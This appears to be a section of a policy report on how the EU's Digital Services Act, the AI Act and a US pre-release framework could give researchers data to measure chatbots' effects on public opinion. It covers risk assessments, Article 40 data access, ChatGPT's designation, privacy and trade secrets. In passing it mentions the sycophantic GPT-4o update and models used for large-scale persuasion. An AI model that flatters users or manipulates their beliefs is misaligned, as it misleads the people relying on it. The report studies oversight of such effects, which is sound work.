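The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create every year, and before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, which are close to what this reference calls aggregate effects. Companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The fine for breaking the rules can reach 6% of global annual turnover.

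The first real test of the duty to assess risks before a launch was TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok released in France and Spain in April 2024. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the scheme was addictive, especially for children who got round the age limit. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without properly assessing its risks, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them voluntarily two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently.

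The Commission acted quickly because it only needed grounds to suspect that TikTok had skipped the assessment, not proof that the rewards had harmed anyone. Even so, it stepped in after the launch, when users had already seen the scheme. It is also hard to tell from the case how the Commission would treat a company that had done the assessment badly.

The same duty is harder to apply to chatbots because it is unclear what counts as a new function. A reward scheme is easy to recognize, but a new model may change every answer slightly without adding a visible feature. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that AI services change quickly through model updates and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. The company is also the first to judge whether an update is likely to have a critical impact. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so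 the company could have concluded in good faith that the update needed no special assessment.

If each major update did require a risk assessment, the duty could slow releases in Europe, a possibility that the legal news service MLex has raised. The delay might incidentally help researchers. If a model reached the United States two months before the EU, they could compare changes in opinion in the two places. But the order would not be random, and national news and VPN use would complicate the comparison, as they did in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban.

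### Requests for data under Article 40

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two kinds of access that Article 40 gives researchers. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can use a five-step process to get data the company keeps private.

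1. The researchers apply to a national regulator. They name the data and the systemic risk they want to study, and show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether they qualify. For most large companies, this is Ireland.
3. If they do, that regulator sends the company a formal request.
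4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing them would endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
5. The researchers receive the data, if necessary only inside a secure system.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission opened the application portal. The request was refused on 19 February 2026, 114 days later. It had failed five of the seven criteria, although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Among other faults, the team had not sufficiently proved its independence or its ability to keep the data secure. Applicants can correct these faults, but OpenAI updates its models so often that a model could easily be out of date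 before researchers learned that their first application had failed.

Other applicants have had similar trouble. Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In May 2026 the Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first formal requests. Accounts from September 2026 disagree about whether anyone had yet obtained access. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarizes a talk in which Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said that regulators had not approved any application for private data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using access to private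 data to study Google's AI summaries. Perhaps they were describing an application still under review. Either way, approvals were very rare at best more than ten months after the portal opened.

Even a successful applicant may disagree with the company about what "data" means, because the Act never defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, analysed what companies told the Commission while it was drafting the detailed rules. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they don't already hold. The final rules give a broad list of examples, including A/B test results, logs of moderation changes, and internal documents, but the list is not in the binding articles.

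For research on public reasoning, Meta's objection matters most. Companies that measure little would have little to disclose, and if a company has never kept a holdout group or asked its users about their opinions, there are no results to request. Under Meta's reading, researchers could obtain an old A/B test that recorded thumbs-up ratings but could not ask the company to add a question about immigration to the next one. A more generous reading would still not let researchers run an experiment, because Article 40 gives them only a right to see data.

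The companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so researchers know what to ask for. Weller considers the catalogues published so far superficial. Annabell found that the fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests, while Meta and Google mainly linked to datasets and tools that were already available.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest rules. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, puts it at the end of November, which appears to be a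 miscalculation, since four months from 31 August ends on 31 December.

The scope of the designation is less clear. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because, among other things, it can search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU but, according to PYMNTS, told the news site Euractiv that its figures include only people who use the search function. OpenAI's public statement on the designation also referred to "ChatGPT search".

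Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, illustrates the difference with an example based on Politico's reporting. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the person goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Most of the effects in the experiments described earlier came from discussions, so a risk assessment that covered only the first kind of use would leave out persuasion and most sycophancy.

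Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment could also cover ChatGPT's chat function. Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one. They also point out that the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. However, when the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the app's social network but not its private messages. The Commission has not settled the question, and OpenAI's first assessment may force it to.

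The boundary could also bias the results. Wright and colleagues found that models make more varied claims when they look up web pages first. An assessment limited to answers that used search would therefore cover only the more varied part of what users read, and could greatly understate the homogenization that users of the whole product experience.

Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the right to public data in Article 40(12) covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Other people's conversations aren't publicly accessible, but the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks might be. In the X case, the Commission decided that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. If the same reasoning applied to a chatbot's answers, researchers could run the daily output tests suggested earlier without risking their accounts. No regulator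 has yet confirmed that it applies.

Even a broad reading would leave some companies out. Google Search and X have been under these rules for years, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X in January 2026, but Anthropic's Claude has not been designated. Researchers studying whether competing chatbots lead their users to the same mistakes could demand records from some companies but would have to rely on voluntary cooperation from the rest.

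### What the 2026 risk reports measure

OpenAI has not yet had to publish a risk assessment under the DSA, so the best guide to what it might contain is other services' reports. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a searchable library of these reports and compared 12 services on four topics that recur in this year's: the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Civic discourse is not among them, so it evidently was not a main theme, though companies still have to address it and some reports had not appeared by 1 December.

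Generative AI now appears throughout the reports. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as made elsewhere, although the Commission was already investigating its own chatbot, Grok, for producing them.

The numbers in the reports don't necessarily measure effects. For example, TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It is unclear what share of all AI-generated videos that was. Even if TikTok had labelled every one, the figure would measure the company's effort, not whether viewers believed the videos or the labels helped. To measure an effect on civic discourse, TikTok would have to compare the beliefs of people who saw labels with those of people who did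 not.

Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. From their description, the assessments mainly list possible harms and existing safeguards. These lists can still be useful, because a company that lists a risk one year has to explain the next year what it did about it. But a reader couldn't use them to tell whether a service had narrowed the variety of opinion.

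Companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, but auditors still provide some check. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, rejected the site's reasons for not verifying ages and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But an auditor can easily establish whether a site checks ages. There is no agreed measure of civic discourse, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own method but would struggle to say that the method was wrong.

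The Commission can also punish a poor assessment. In May 2026, almost exactly two years after designating the online marketplace Temu, it fined the company €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. Investigators could buy goods from Temu and check whether they were legal, which is much simpler than checking a claim that a chatbot has no effect on opinion. A chatbot updated as often as GPT-4o could also go through ten updates in two years.

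Outsiders may have to wait for a company to publish its assessment before they can check it. The European Commission declined to release a risk report by the company X after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that it consider doing so (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission argued that it could presume such reports to be confidential. The Ombudsman disagreed because, under the law, the reports are meant to become public eventually, but her recommendations are not binding.

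### Before release: the AI Act and the US framework

The EU's AI Act regulates the models behind the services that the DSA covers. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must test their most capable models before release for four named dangers, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages.

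For each danger, the developer has to evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code allows simulations and studies with people, among other methods, so a survey experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues would fit well. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models.

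The word "strategic" limits the code's requirements. It plainly covers a company or government using a model to turn voters against a policy, as Velez and colleagues tried to do with universal basic income, but doesn't obviously cover a billion people picking up the same three arguments because the model tends to produce them. Signatories must also consider other risks to society, including risks to democratic processes, so a conscientious developer could test for homogenization. But the code doesn't mention it or specify what to measure or how large a fall in variety would be unacceptable.

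In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order rules out a licensing requirement, but argues that the government's actions since then amount to one. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework's tests cover persuasion.

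Thirty days would be enough for output tests and for a survey experiment with one conversation per person, but not for following up with those people a month later. An eight-week field experiment would not end until about four weeks after the launch. The government would have access only to the model, so to learn how the public responds to it, officials would have to recruit people and get their consent, which would take part of the 30 days.

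### The records researchers would need

None of these laws gives researchers everything they would need to measure an aggregate effect. The table lists the main records and how researchers in the EU might obtain them. The Article 40(4) right mentioned there is untested for chatbots and may not extend beyond search.

| Record | What researchers could do with it | Possible route in the EU |
|---|---|---|
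| Dated history of models, system prompts, search tools and memory settings | Separate the effect of a new version from the effect of later changes | Article 40(4) |
| Results of past A/B tests | Check whether a version changed how long people talk, what they ask and how often they question an answer | Article 40(4), since the detailed rules mention such tests |
| Surveys of a long-term holdout group | Measure slow changes in opinion and deference | None unless the company creates the group |
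| Weekly counts of topics, by version and country | Estimate how many people a slant would reach | Article 40(4) |
| Conversations, in a secure system | Measure the variety of arguments and sycophancy in real use | Article 40(4), or donations from users |
| Usage records of panel members | Link what people used to how their beliefs changed | The members' own right to a copy |
| Access to retired versions | Put the same questions to old and new models | None |
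| Amount of user conversations and AI-written text in the training data | Estimate the strength of the feedback loop | Article 40(4), if the company keeps such figures |

The version history should come first because it is easy to provide, and Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed that the other records are hard to interpret without it. The holdout group is the hardest to obtain. It can't be added later because once everyone has the new version, researchers can't learn what people would have thought if they had kept the old one, even with a legal right to the company's data.

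Retired versions of a chatbot are easy to overlook, but researchers may need to test them. If a researcher finds in 2028 that opinions on a policy began to converge in early 2027, the obvious next step is to ask the early 2027 version about that policy. The researcher can't do this if the company has deleted the model.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to protect conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and removing their names does not make the text anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters had identified one of the users, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot reveals far more than a search query, often about friends and relatives who never consented.

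For many of the questions here, though, researchers don't need the text. Anthropic published the share of Claude conversations that touched on politics without releasing any of the conversations. Companies can protect such counts further with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that the published figure hardly depends on whether any one person is in the data. If each person can change a count by at most 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

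√2 ÷ ε

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With a strict setting of ε = 0.1, the noise is about 14 people. Suppose that 800 of the 13,600 people in a trial group discussed politics in a given week. An error of 14 is less than 2% of the count, and smaller than the sampling error of about 27. In a town with 50 users, of whom three discussed politics, the same noise would make the figure useless. Protection also weakens with every further count about the same people, so the company has to ration the counts or add more noise.

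Measuring the variety of arguments requires the text of conversations. Researchers could send their code to the company and receive only the results, as the academics did in the 2020 partnership with Meta. This protects users well, but researchers must trust the company to run the code on the right data. An independent institution could run a secure system instead, but that would require copying sensitive conversations to a second place.

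Weller is less sympathetic to the privacy objection. She points out that platforms told the Commission their data were too sensitive to share with researchers, while regularly selling such data to customers. That reply may be fair for social media, but it is weaker against a chatbot company that doesn't sell its users' conversations. Still, data protection law need not be an obstacle. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, treats limits on data collection as one way to reduce systemic risk. According to the guidelines, a company that identifies such risks will probably also have to carry out a formal data protection assessment.

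Article 40 lets companies object to data requests to protect trade secrets. A system prompt, for example, may reveal how a company solved a difficult problem, and A/B tests reveal what it plans to launch. But a company could also use the objection to delay a request until the model in question was obsolete.

The objection is weakest for system prompts. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode, so secrecy can't be essential to running a chatbot. A company that still wanted to keep its prompts secret could publish a cryptographic hash each time it changed one. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one letter produces a completely different code. Competitors couldn't work out the prompt from the hash, but an auditor shown the prompt six months later could recalculate the hash to prove that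 the company hadn't rewritten it. Researchers would also know about each change as soon as the company published the new hash.

Delaying publication could also protect the results of A/B tests. If companies replace their models every few months, the details of a test lose most of their commercial value within a year. Publishing them then would be soon enough for research on slow changes in opinion, but too late for a decision about the tested model. For that decision, the company would have to show the results in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor before the launch, and publish them afterwards.
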